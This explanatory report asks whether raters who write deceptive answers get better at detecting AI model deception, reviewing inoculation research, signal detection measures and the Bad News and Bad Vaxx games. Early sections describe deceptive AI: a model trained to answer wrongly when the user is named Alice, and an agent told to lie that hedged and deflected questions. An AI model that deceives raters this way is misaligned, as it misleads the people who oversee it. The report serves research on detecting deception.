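# Can producing deceptive AI outputs train evaluators to detect model deception?

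## What the question asks and how detection is measured

Evaluators, or raters, are people who judge the outputs of AI models. Developers use their judgments to train models, run safety tests and control the quality of answers. Raters often miss falsehoods that sound plausible. Some of those falsehoods may be model deception, meaning output or conduct that leads people to a false belief and serves some goal or trained tendency of the model. An innocent error is not deception. One proposed remedy is a production exercise, in which raters write deceptive answers themselves, on the theory that this will teach them to recognise other deceptions. Psychologists have tried similar exercises mostly on members of the public and with deceptions written by people, so the results don't apply directly to professional raters and AI models.

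### Four things a rater may have to spot

Suppose a rater must accept or flag an AI model's four-paragraph answer about the history of a canal. The answer is clear and correct except that it cites a 1987 engineering survey that nobody carried out. *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025), a dataset of AI answers to questions about scientific papers, calls such a response a hallucination, which it defines as "fluent but false".

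Detection is difficult in large part because model outputs are fluent. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators tended to trust well-written answers. They filled in gaps, explained away contradictions, and were less likely to check an answer's facts once it seemed useful and on topic. Even people assigned to mark faults do so unreliably. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed 108 markings that human annotators had made in texts and judged only 45.3% correct.

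To spot an error such as the invented survey, a rater needs to know only that the claim is false. Spotting a manipulation technique, such as a false choice between two options or an appeal to fear, is a different task because the message can be true. The canal answer uses no such technique. A rater may also have to judge whether an AI wrote a text, but knowing this doesn't show whether the text is correct.

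Deception by the model is harder to establish than any of these. The survey might be a slip. It might be there because training rewarded answers with impressive citations, or because the false belief served some aim of the model. The words are the same in each case. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. They give the example of a model that researchers trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. That looks more like a reflex than an attempt to make Alice believe anything. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to put the model in closely related situations, vary what it has reason to believe, and see whether its conduct changes. A rater with a single answer cannot do that. The rater can only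 flag, and whoever scores the rater must know on other grounds which answers were deceptive. (The wider sense of model deception also takes in trained tendencies such as flattery. Smith and colleagues leave those out, because developers can measure and correct them by ordinary means.)

Being good at one of these tasks doesn't necessarily make someone good at another. Most people are bad at recognising AI authorship. In research summarised by *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), they were right 50–52% of the time on AI-written self-descriptions, where guessing gives 50%, and only about 55% of the time on machine-written text after training. People who use language models constantly can be extremely good at it. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes five such users whose majority vote misjudged 1 of 300 nonfiction articles, but that result doesn't suggest they would have noticed the missing survey.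 Similarly, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues found in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* that teaching people to identify manipulation techniques did not, by itself, make them better at telling true from false.

In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two AI agents, one of which had permission to lie about a fictional crime. Players identified the deceptive agent in 56.6% of 415 completed games, while a simple statistical classifier using only features such as length, hedging and question marks reached 75.6%. The deceptive agent hedged more and turned questions back on the player three times as often as the honest one. The canal answer calls for questions about specific facts, but players who asked such questions in this experiment did no better than the rest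 (52.8% against 59.5%). The deceptive agent was playing a role set by its instructions, and Smith and colleagues doubt that such role-play amounts to strategic deception, so a model with aims of its own may not show the same style.

The four skills may still be related. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers rated news texts separately for AI authorship and for authenticity. As a group they could not tell machine-written from human-written news, but those who called themselves familiar with fake news were more accurate on both scales (correlations of 0.35 and 0.29). With correlations of that size, a person could easily be good at judging authorship and poor at judging authenticity, or the reverse.

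### Inoculation theory

The case for production exercises comes largely from inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s amid fears that captors were brainwashing American soldiers. Van der Linden and Roozenbeek explain the medical analogy behind the theory in *Psychological Inoculation Against Fake News*. A vaccine contains a weakened virus, which prompts the body to make antibodies that later protect it against the real one. McGuire thought that a person who met a weakened form of a misleading argument would build up resistance to the full-strength version. Psychologists often call the method prebunking when it targets misinformation.

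The treatment combines forewarning with a weakened dose. Forewarning tells people that somebody is about to try to mislead them, which gives them a reason to be on guard. The weakened dose then presents an example and refutes it. Van der Linden and Roozenbeek describe a test of this treatment in which 2,167 American adults estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Reading the true figure, over 97%, raised their estimates by about 20 percentage points, but a misleading petition shown beside the figure cancelled the gain. A short warning preserved about a third of the gain, and a warning with a detailed rebuttal of the petition preserved about two thirds.

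Participants in that experiment only read what the researchers gave them, which makes it passive inoculation. Trecek-King and Cook (2023), in *Combining different inoculation types to increase student engagement and build resilience*, contrast this with active inoculation, in which the learner does some of the work. McGuire suspected that people would gain more if they generated the arguments themselves. Van der Linden and Roozenbeek went further by having learners take the role of the deceiver, which is the version a production exercise resembles. They concede in a note that later research has not always found the active form stronger, possibly because inventing arguments is mentally taxing. McGuire also had a different purpose, which was to protect beliefs that people already held, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. A rater usually has no prior view of the canal to protect and has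 to sort good answers from bad ones, so resisting every answer would be a failure.

### Why writing deceptions might help, and why it might not

One reason to expect a benefit is that people remember material better when they generate it than when they read it, a finding known as the generation effect. Wong (2023), in *Deliberate Erring Improves Far Transfer of Learning More Than Errorless Elaboration*, tested something closer to deception. Students studied scientific texts by deliberately writing wrong versions of the concepts and then correcting them. They were better at applying those concepts in a distant field than when they had written correct elaborations. Deliberate erring also worked better than spotting and correcting other students' errors, which is roughly the comparison between writing a deception and studying one.

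Other laboratories have had mixed results with the effect. *Erring on the Side of Caution* (Mera, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments on the basic memory benefit. In both, people recalled the material no better after making and correcting errors than after copying it out. *Improve Learning*, a teaching note from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, summarises an experiment by Qiang, Ma and Li (2025) in which students who made and corrected errors scored half a standard deviation higher a week later than students who had practised recall. All of these experiments measured how well people learned a subject. A rater who writes a false answer about canals may well learn more about canals without getting better at noticing false answers about other subjects.

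Producing deceptive outputs might also teach raters how deception is done. To write a convincing falsehood, a rater has to decide which detail to invent, how much true material to put around it, and what a hurried reader won't check. Making these choices may help the rater know where to look for deception in other answers. Taking the deceiver's side could also lead the rater to ask what purpose a given answer would serve if it were dishonest.

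People seem to know more about deception than their detection scores suggest. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), participants rewrote truthful statements to sound deceptive and deceptive statements to sound truthful. They added and removed cues much as theories of deception predict, although people asked to detect deception do barely better than chance. Perhaps people don't use this knowledge when judging statements, and an exercise would prompt them to use it. It is also possible that knowing how to produce deception does little to help people detect it, in which case more practice at producing it will not help either.

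In the same experiment, the language model almost entirely failed to make truthful accounts look deceptive, which suggests that a model does not readily produce the cues people associate with lying. This points to an obstacle, because raters who write deceptions learn their own tricks, which may differ from a model's. Wong notes that to carry knowledge into a new setting, a person must recognise that it applies, recall it, and use it correctly. A rater can fail at the first step if the trick is unfamiliar.

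People who write practice deceptions often get no feedback either, because they can't find out whether a false answer fools anyone unless someone else reads it. Feedback may be only a small part of the solution, though. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) pooled 30 training studies in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* and found that training based on feedback had only small effects, while teaching people which features of the wording to attend to had larger ones.

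The exercise may also leave raters more confident but no more skilled. Learners are poor judges of what has helped them. Wong's students did not recognise the benefit of making errors even after taking the test that showed it. Raters could as easily make the opposite mistake: they might enjoy writing clever lies and feel trained without having improved. Their own opinion of the exercise is therefore weak evidence that it works.

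Lastly, training may make people suspicious of everything, which can look like skill because a suspicious rater catches more deceptions. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, examined this in police work, partly by showing crime interviews to 49 investigators. Neither training nor experience improved the ability to tell lies from truths, but both appeared to make a verdict of "deceit" more likely. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, argue that two popular fake-news games have a similar effect, though this remains disputed. Training need not make people more suspicious, however. In the studies that Hauch and colleagues pooled, trained people became better at identifying lies (an effect of 0.42 standard deviations) and stayed about as good as before at identifying truths (0.06), the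 pattern expected from a real improvement in detection.

### Telling skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on perception, can measure the two separately. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues explain how to apply it to judgements of truth in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*. For a rater looking for deception, the deceptive answers are the signal. The hit rate is the share of deceptive answers that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest answers that the rater flags.

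The theory assumes that every answer arouses some amount of suspicion and that the rater flags whatever passes a threshold. Deceptive answers arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves that sit partly on top of each other. Discrimination is the distance between the curves. Response bias is the rater's general readiness to call things deceptive, and it depends on where the threshold lies. The formulas are:

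d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of 0 means the rater cannot tell the groups apart. The value of c is positive when the rater is reluctant to flag and negative when the rater flags readily.

Before training, a hypothetical rater flags 60% of deceptive answers and 20% of honest ones. The z-values are 0.253 and −0.842, which gives a d′ of about 1.10 and a c of about 0.29. After an exercise in producing deceptive answers, the rater flags 75% of deceptive answers and 33% of honest ones. For comparison, the table also includes a rater who reaches 75% while still flagging only 20% of honest answers.

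| | Deceptive answers flagged | Honest answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| After training | 75% | 33% | 1.11 | −0.12 |
| Genuine improvement | 75% | 20% | 1.52 | 0.08 |

With 100 deceptive and 100 honest answers, the trained rater catches 15 more deceptions but also wrongly flags 13 more honest answers. Discrimination, the ability to tell the two kinds apart, has not changed. The rater could have got the same result without the exercise by deciding to flag more answers. The change may still be worthwhile, depending on how common deceptive answers are and how much harm a false alarm does. A test containing only deceptive answers would have shown detection rising from 60% to 75% but not the increase in false alarms.

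Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that c can change because the rater's threshold moved or because all the items, true and false alike, came to seem more dubious. Both produce the same scores. A rater who catches every deception has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite, so d′ can't be calculated directly. One common correction replaces 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of deceptive items, so a perfect score on 20 items counts as 97.5%.

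The formulas for d′ and c also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If raters give each answer a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, researchers can use a measure that does not need this assumption. They treat each point on the scale as a possible threshold, work out the hit rate and false-alarm rate at each, and plot one against the other. The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance performance, and an AUC of 1 means every deceptive item scored higher than every honest one.

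A small case shows how it works. Say a rater gives three deceptive answers scores of 6, 4 and 3, and three honest answers scores of 5, 2 and 1. That makes nine possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer, and the deceptive answer has the higher score in seven of them, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. If the rater grows more suspicious and adds a point to every score, the order stays the same and so does the AUC. (Under the bell-curve model, the rater in the table also has an AUC of about 0.78, both before and after training.)

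Much of the literature uses a discernment score instead of d′ or AUC. This score is the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) shows that the score can change with how people use the rating scale, even when their ability to tell true from fake stays the same. A general loss of trust therefore need not lower both averages equally and leave the difference unchanged. In the paper's model, people rated news from 1 to 7 for truthfulness, and their ability was fixed by keeping the bell curves for true and fake news one standard deviation apart. When raters spread their answers across the whole scale, the averages were 4.499 for true news and 3.501 for fake, a discernment score of 0.997. The score rose to 1.184 when they gave high ratings less readily, and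 to 2.180 when they gave mostly 1s and 7s. The AUC varied by only 0.019 across the three cases.

This matters for production exercises because they could easily change how people use a rating scale. Someone who has just spent half an hour writing lies may start rating more harshly or more emphatically, and either change can raise a discernment score. A study can therefore report a gain in discernment even if discrimination has not improved. Computing the AUC from the original ratings would show whether it has.

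Readers comparing studies should also check which items count as the signal. Batailler and colleagues, like Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, treat truth as the signal, so a hit is a true item called true and a false alarm is a fake item called true. Under that convention, the rater in the table has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40% before training, and 67% and 25% afterwards. d′ and AUC are unchanged, but c has the opposite sign, at −0.29 before training and 0.12 afterwards. A "conservative" rater in those papers is reluctant to call items true and so calls more of them fake, whereas a conservative rater is reluctant to flag items as deceptive when deception is the signal.

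## Playing a producer of fake news in the Bad News game

Bad News is a free browser game in which the player runs a fake-news operation. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, then both psychologists at the University of Cambridge, developed it with DROG, a Dutch media platform, as an active form of inoculation against misinformation. It is the best-known exercise of its kind, and people have played it more than a million times. Its developers report that players get better at spotting misinformation. Critics who reanalysed the same data concluded that players mainly become more suspicious of all news.

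### What players do

Players start as an anonymous user of a simulated Twitter and try to build a fake-news empire. They must attract followers while staying credible, and the game shows a meter for each. According to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, players lose if their credibility falls to zero and win by using all six of the game's techniques. Their final score is their number of followers.

The techniques are impersonating people online, using emotional language, driving groups apart, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. Players earn a badge for each one. The game takes about 15 minutes.

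Players of Bad News write very little and mostly choose between options, although *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) describes the game as encouraging them to generate their own content. For example, they pick one of several fake stories to share, and the game's meters go up or down. *The Landscape of Misinformation Literacy Games* (Abed, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 54 games, puts Bad News among the "choice-based" simulations, and notes that such games often give players limited freedom within a fixed decision tree.

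Bad News is a weak version of a production exercise because its designers have already decided what to invent and how to make it convincing. A rater writing a false answer would have to work out both alone. A player can learn what the six techniques are, and why someone would use them, without constructing a falsehood.

Abed and colleagues found eight other games in which players create the misinformation themselves. In six games, including one called FakeYou, players compete by making fakes and trying to detect other players' fakes, so they can also find out whether a fake fooled anyone. Researchers have studied these games much less than Bad News.

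### The first evaluations

Roozenbeek and van der Linden published the first evaluation in 2019. They built an optional survey into the game that asked players to rate the reliability of the same five news items before and after playing, on a scale from 1 to 7. About 14,000 players rated the items both times. Ratings of the three fake items, which the researchers had written themselves, fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations each, and the average effect for the three combined was 0.52 standard deviations. Ratings of the two true items changed by 0.04 standard deviations or less.

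That survey had no control group, so the ratings might have fallen anyway when people saw the items a second time. Basol and colleagues therefore recruited 196 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned them to play either Bad News or Tetris for 15 minutes. (The group sizes in the paper, 96 and 102, add up to 198.) Before and after playing, everyone rated 18 invented Twitter posts that were not in the game, three for each technique.

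The average rating fell by 0.45 points among Bad News players and by 0.09 points among Tetris players. The difference of 0.36 points is modest on a seven-point scale, but it amounts to 0.60 standard deviations because changes varied little from person to person. The effect differed by technique, from 0.14 for polarising posts to 0.58 for posts that discredit opponents.

Bad News players also became more confident in their ratings, by 0.52 standard deviations compared with Tetris players. Basol and colleagues found this increase only among people whose ratings had moved in the right direction. But every post in the analysis was fake, so a lower rating always counted as an improvement, and a player who had come to distrust everything would have counted as improved.

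Basol and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the game helped people recognise real news, even though they had shown participants three true posts. They did not report the ratings of those posts.

Nearly all the early tests used very few true items, which causes several problems. One is that AUC becomes a crude measure. In the 2019 survey, each player's ratings give only six pairs of one true and one fake item, so reversing how a player ranks a single pair changes that player's AUC by 0.17.

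Because there were only two true items, the result also depends heavily on which two the researchers chose. The 2019 items said that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union in 2019. Players had heard both many times and rated them 6.10 out of 7 on average before playing, so a game was unlikely to change their minds. The three fake items were less clear-cut and averaged 2.61. One said that a salary dispute would delay the eighth season of *Game of Thrones*. A game that made people doubt everything could therefore have lowered the fake ratings and left the true ones unchanged.

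Weak testing is common in this field. Of the 54 games that Abed and colleagues reviewed, 30 had an accompanying research paper, and researchers had tested nine in randomised trials. Samples ranged from six people to 450,569. Most studies reported that players became better at telling true from false, but several found no gain, and some measured only whether players thought they had improved. In one study, players believed they had learned something although their scores had not risen. In another, players caught more false news but also mislabelled more true news.

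The same gap appears in inoculation research more broadly. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* reviews 42 experiments. Researchers reported how credible people found misinformation in 31 of them and how credible they found real information in 26, but reported how well people told the two apart in only 12.

### The 2023 reanalysis

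Modirrousta-Galian and Higham looked for evaluations of fake-news games that had collected ratings of both true and fake items and whose raw data they could obtain. Of the five papers that qualified, four were about Bad News and one was about Go Viral!, a similar five-minute game about COVID-19 that teaches three techniques.

For each participant, they calculated the AUC and an index of response bias called B″D, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher for people more inclined to call items fake. The table gives the averages of both measures for most of the groups.

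| Group | True and fake items | AUC before and after | Bias before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 survey, Bad News | 2 and 3 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Basol and colleagues, Bad News | 3 and 18 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Basol and colleagues, Tetris | 3 and 18 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| 2020 study, Bad News, item set A | 2 and 6 | 0.75, 0.78 | 0.21, 0.36 |
| 2020 study, Bad News, item set B | 2 and 6 | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.14, 0.17 |
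| 2020 study, no game, item set B | 2 and 6 | 0.80, 0.79 | 0.06, 0.08 |
| 2021 survey, Go Viral! | 3 and 3 | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.03, 0.13 |

Discrimination improved slightly in the 2019 survey, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the two very familiar true items. The true posts that Basol and colleagues did not report were as obscure as the fake ones. One said that overnight television ratings for the Super Bowl had hit a ten-year low. Before playing, participants rated the true posts 4.57 on average and the fake posts 3.23. On this fairer test, the rise in AUC was small enough to be due to chance, but the shift towards calling posts fake was large.

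In the 2020 study, also by Roozenbeek and van der Linden's group, the game's measured effect depended on which items players rated. The researchers used two sets of items, and for each set, some players rated it before the game and others after. Players became more suspicious of the items in set A, the harder set, but their ratings of set B barely changed. The game seems to affect people mainly when they are unsure to begin with.

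Roozenbeek and van der Linden argued in 2019 that the game worked because ratings of fake items fell much more than ratings of true ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reply that suspicion alone can produce this pattern. Suppose people believe 98% of true items and 50% of fake ones, and then raise their threshold for belief by half a standard deviation. Under the bell-curve model, they will now believe 94% of true items (a drop of 4 percentage points) and 31% of fake ones (a drop of 19), but d′ is unchanged.

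In the pooled results, discrimination rose by 0.17 standard deviations in the eight groups that played a fake-news game and by 0.09 in the five groups that did not. The difference of 0.08 was not statistically significant. Response bias rose by 0.57 in the game groups and 0.16 in the others, a statistically significant difference of 0.41.

These figures are stronger evidence that the games make people suspicious than that they leave discrimination unchanged. The test statistic for the difference of 0.08 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so the analysis could have missed a useful effect. The average AUC rose in seven of the eight game groups and stayed level in the other, but the average rise was only about 0.02, or two more pairs in every hundred put in the right order. Part of that gain came from a Go Viral! experiment that used easier items in its follow-up test, where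 people who had played Tetris also improved.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suggest several reasons why players might become more suspicious. The game may simply remind them that fake news is a problem. Players may also learn to recognise the techniques and then find them in honest news, which often uses emotional or polarising language. The same could happen to people who rate AI answers. An honest answer can criticise someone or describe something frightening, and a rater who has learned to look for such content might flag it.

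People may also have been stricter in the second round of ratings because they noticed during the first that most of the items were fake. This can't be the whole explanation, because Tetris players saw the same posts as Bad News players and hardly changed, and Go Viral! players became stricter even though half of their items were true.

Extra suspicion is also a problem because people already tend to be too suspicious of news. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) summarises 303 results from 67 papers on how people judge news. In 203 of those results, people made more errors on true news than on false news.

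### Later experiments

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports a later experiment by a separate team, which also found that the game made people more likely to call posts false but had "little if any effect" on their ability to tell true posts from false ones.

Both the 2019 survey and the experiment by Basol and colleagues used fake posts that researchers had made up, so people might have reacted differently to real misinformation. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) tested this in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, using stories that had gone viral on social media. They recruited 2,188 players through the game's website over two experiments and reported that playing the game made people more resistant to real misinformation that used the techniques it teaches. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also reanalysed these data and found a meaningful rise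 in suspicion but no meaningful gain in discrimination. In their own experiment, which used a larger set of true and fake items that had appeared online, the game changed neither.

The strongest result in the game's favour came from an experiment in India by Iyengar, Gupta and Priya (2022). Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data with their own method and still found a clear improvement in how well players told real headlines from fake ones. They suggested that the game might work better outside Western countries, but they also noted that the experiment had no control group and that everyone rated one set of headlines before playing and a different set afterwards. If the second set was easier, scores would have risen even if the game had no effect.

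*Re-examining the bad news game* (2025) describes a preregistered repeat of the Indian experiment that varied which headlines came first. Neither discrimination nor response bias changed overall, and discrimination didn't change among participants who saw the headlines in the original order. Easier headlines are therefore a less likely explanation for the first result, since they should have raised scores again. The original gain may have been a fluke or may have depended on who took part.

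### The 2025 meta-analysis

The largest analysis supports the game's developers. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with a total of 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, and that neither made people more suspicious in general. This contradicts the 2023 reanalysis on both points.

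Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of data. Three quarters of Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's 17,867 participants came from the five-item 2019 survey, and they looked at only two games. Simchon and colleagues had more than twice as many experiments and included videos, so their average is for inoculation in general and could differ from the effect of Bad News alone.

The statistical methods differ too. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated a separate AUC for each person. Someone who rated only two or three true items gets a very noisy score, and noise makes a gain look smaller when researchers express it in standard deviations. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effects in all the experiments together but lets them differ between experiments. Such a model works better with sparse data from each person, so it is more likely to detect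 a small improvement.

The two findings on discrimination are easier to reconcile than they look. A sample of 37,025 people is enough to detect a consistent but quite small gain, and a gain that small would fit within the margin of error of the 2023 analysis. The findings on suspicion are harder to reconcile, because the shift in the 2023 analysis was sizeable and a separate team also found it.

The researchers also have different stakes in the answer. Van der Linden, who helped create Bad News, and Stephan Lewandowsky, a leading proponent of inoculation, both co-wrote the 2025 meta-analysis. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford praises their work for its preregistration, open data and open code, and says it moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. His one hesitation is that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group, so adding more of them doesn't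 help if they share a flaw. He gives the example of fake items with clear but unrealistic signs of being false, which people could learn to spot without getting better at judging real news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham declared no conflicts of interest, but they did not preregister their reanalysis.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint covering 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, reached the opposite conclusion from Simchon and colleagues. It reports that inoculation made people stricter without improving their discrimination. But most of the participants received some other treatment or none. According to the preprint's supplement, only 729 received inoculation in the main analysis and 2,711 in an extended one, not counting 1,466 who also received feedback. The preprint is therefore much weaker evidence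 about inoculation than the 2025 meta-analysis. Paying people was the only treatment that improved discrimination without making them stricter, which suggests that some mistakes come from a lack of effort.

Pfänder and Altay are running a meta-analysis of all kinds of misinformation interventions, which may provide a more independent assessment. In their preregistration, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), they plan to calculate d′ and c from each experiment's original data. In June 2025 they presented partial data from 13 experiments, which tested interventions such as warning labels and media literacy tips but no games. They said it was "not (yet) clear" whether such interventions improve discrimination or only increase scepticism. They do not seem to have published full results since.

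For now, the evidence that Bad News improves discrimination comes mostly from the people who developed it, and others failed to replicate the one striking result from elsewhere. This could reflect bias, but it could also be because the developers often write their fake posts to illustrate the techniques that the game teaches, so a player who has learned the six techniques is well prepared for the test. Recognizing these techniques would be a real but narrow skill, and it would not help a rater notice an error like the invented canal survey.

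### Whether producing the fake news makes the difference

The experiment by Basol and colleagues shows that training that includes some production can do more than no training to reduce people's trust in fake posts. Unlike Tetris players, Bad News players also receive warnings about manipulation, learn six techniques, see examples and earn badges. Any of these could be responsible for the effect, and Basol and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a comparison group doing something similarly demanding.

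A 2021 experiment with Go Viral! came closer to separating the effects of playing and reading. Participants played the game, looked at a series of infographics, or played Tetris. According to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's summary of the original results, both the game and infographic groups rated fake posts as more manipulative than the Tetris group did. The game group also rated true posts as more manipulative, but the infographic group did not. The infographics therefore provided the intended benefit without the added suspicion, although the game's benefit lasted longer.

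Simchon and colleagues' finding that videos improve discrimination also suggests that inoculation can work without practice at deceiving, since people who watch a video produce nothing. Production might still add some benefit, but comparing a whole game with a whole set of infographics can't show this, since the two differ in length, content and how much people enjoy them.

Playing the manipulator may also not be the most direct way to learn detection. Abed and colleagues call the relationship between the goal and the method of such games "somewhat contradictory", because players practise manipulating people when the aim is to notice manipulation. A fair test would give two groups the same warnings, explanations and examples, but have only one group produce deceptions. Both groups would then judge equal numbers of true and false items that were new to them.

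## Spreading or fighting vaccine misinformation in the Bad Vaxx game

Bad Vaxx is a browser game about vaccine misinformation. It has two versions, one in which players spread misinformation and one in which they fight it, and both teach players about the same manipulation techniques. Researchers can therefore test whether taking the deceiver's side is instructive, which evaluations of Bad News could not do because everyone who plays that game is a deceiver. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) compared the two versions in three randomised experiments with 2,326 American adults. Both versions helped people tell manipulative posts from harmless ones, but fighting misinformation helped more than spreading it.

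### The two versions

The game takes about 15 minutes and simulates a social media platform. Its four characters each use a technique common in anti-vaccine material. Ann McDotal tells emotional stories, Dr. Forge fakes expertise and produces pseudoscience, Ali Natural argues that whatever is natural must be good (the naturalistic fallacy), and Mystic Mac spreads conspiracy theories. In the "evil" version, the player becomes the characters' apprentice and helps them spread misinformation. In the "good" version, the player tries to defeat them and reduce their influence.

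Appel and colleagues saw reasons why either role might work better. Playing a manipulator may make people uncomfortable and a little threatened by what they do in the game, which could motivate them to resist manipulation later. But fighting misinformation may feel more natural, so people may enjoy that role more and pay closer attention. The researchers preregistered a prediction that both versions would do better than no training, but none about which role would work better.

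Of the 54 games that Abed and colleagues reviewed, 17 cast the player as someone on the side of good information and seven as a bad actor. But most games offer only one role, and comparing two different games can't isolate the effect of the role.

### How the experiments worked

Appel and colleagues recruited 690 people in November 2020, 557 in January 2021 and 1,079 in October 2021, all through Prolific. They chose the third sample to be representative of the US population. In each study, they randomly assigned participants to the good version, the evil version or Tetris.

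Participants then rated 12 social media posts about vaccines. The researchers wrote two forms of each post, one that used a technique from the game and a harmless one on the same subject. For example, the conspiratorial form of one post said that the government had wiped a vaccine database to hide a rise in injuries, while the harmless form said that the US had launched a database on vaccine injuries. Each participant saw one randomly chosen form of each post, and so rated about six manipulative posts and six harmless ones. This is a fairer test than the early Bad News surveys, which included only two or three true items.

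Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each post was manipulative, that they were confident in this judgement, and that they would share the post. The discernment score here is the difference between the average manipulativeness ratings of the two kinds of post.

### How the roles affected people's ratings

The table shows how much each group's ratings differed from the Tetris players' ratings. The first three rows give the differences in points on the seven-point scale, and the last row pools the studies and gives the differences in standard deviations.

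| | Good role: manipulative posts | Good role: harmless posts | Good role: discernment | Evil role: manipulative posts | Evil role: harmless posts | Evil role: discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | +0.40 | −0.10 | +0.49 | +0.19 | +0.01 | +0.18 |
| Study 2 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.41 | +0.32 | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Study 3 | +0.36 | −0.14 | +0.50 | +0.43 | +0.10 | +0.33 |
| Pooled | +0.33 | −0.10 | +0.31 | +0.29 | +0.07 | +0.16 |

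Both roles made people more suspicious of manipulative posts, and by about the same amount. But good players rated harmless posts as slightly less manipulative than Tetris players did, while evil players rated them as slightly more manipulative. The evil role therefore improved discernment only about half as much as the good role did. The good role's improvement was statistically significant in all three studies, while the evil role's was significant only in Study 3.

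In Study 3, evil players gave harmless posts an average rating of 3.30, significantly higher than the 3.07 from good players. Tetris players averaged about 3.21, which did not differ significantly from either group. This suggests that good players trusted harmless posts more than evil players did, but it does not establish that playing a deceiver made people distrust them.

When Appel and colleagues compared the two roles directly, good players scored higher on discernment than evil players in every study, but the difference was not significant in any single one. A difference this small is hard to detect with a few hundred people per group. In the pooled analysis in their supplement, evil players scored 0.14 standard deviations lower on discernment than good players (p = 0.006, margin of error about 0.1). Evil players also rated harmless posts as 0.17 standard deviations more manipulative,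 while the two groups' ratings of manipulative posts did not differ significantly.

The pooled results deserve some caution because Appel and colleagues preregistered the pooling only before Study 3, after they had the results of the first two studies. They acknowledge that some methodologists would not accept this. Still, the order of the groups did not depend on pooling. The good role was also ahead on discernment in every study when the statistical models allowed for differences between participants and between posts.

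The roles differed more clearly in what people said they would share. In Studies 1 and 3, good players had significantly better sharing discernment than evil players, meaning a larger gap between their willingness to share harmless posts and manipulative ones. Compared with playing Tetris, playing the good role widened this gap by 0.34 standard deviations and playing the evil role widened it by 0.11. Most of the good role's improvement came from greater willingness to share harmless posts, as people were already reluctant to share manipulative ones and had little room to improve. These results matter less for evaluators, who judge answers rather than share them. People also don't always share what they say they would.

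### Whether players gained skill or only suspicion

The good role can't have worked only by making people more suspicious, because ratings of harmless posts fell or stayed the same. With the evil role, ratings of both harmless and manipulative posts rose, so suspicion could explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it. Harmless posts started lower on the scale and had more room to rise, yet in Study 3 their ratings rose by only 0.10 points, compared with 0.43 for manipulative posts.

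Another possibility, which Higham and colleagues raised, is that players came to give more extreme ratings. That would move the ratings of manipulative and harmless posts in opposite directions, as happened with the good role. Appel and colleagues relied on discernment scores, but they have published their data, so other researchers could calculate the AUC for each role.

Players of both versions also became more confident in their ratings of manipulative posts, by just under 0.2 standard deviations, while their confidence about harmless posts didn't change. The two roles raised confidence about equally even though the evil role improved discernment less, so confidence was again a poor measure of how much players had benefited.

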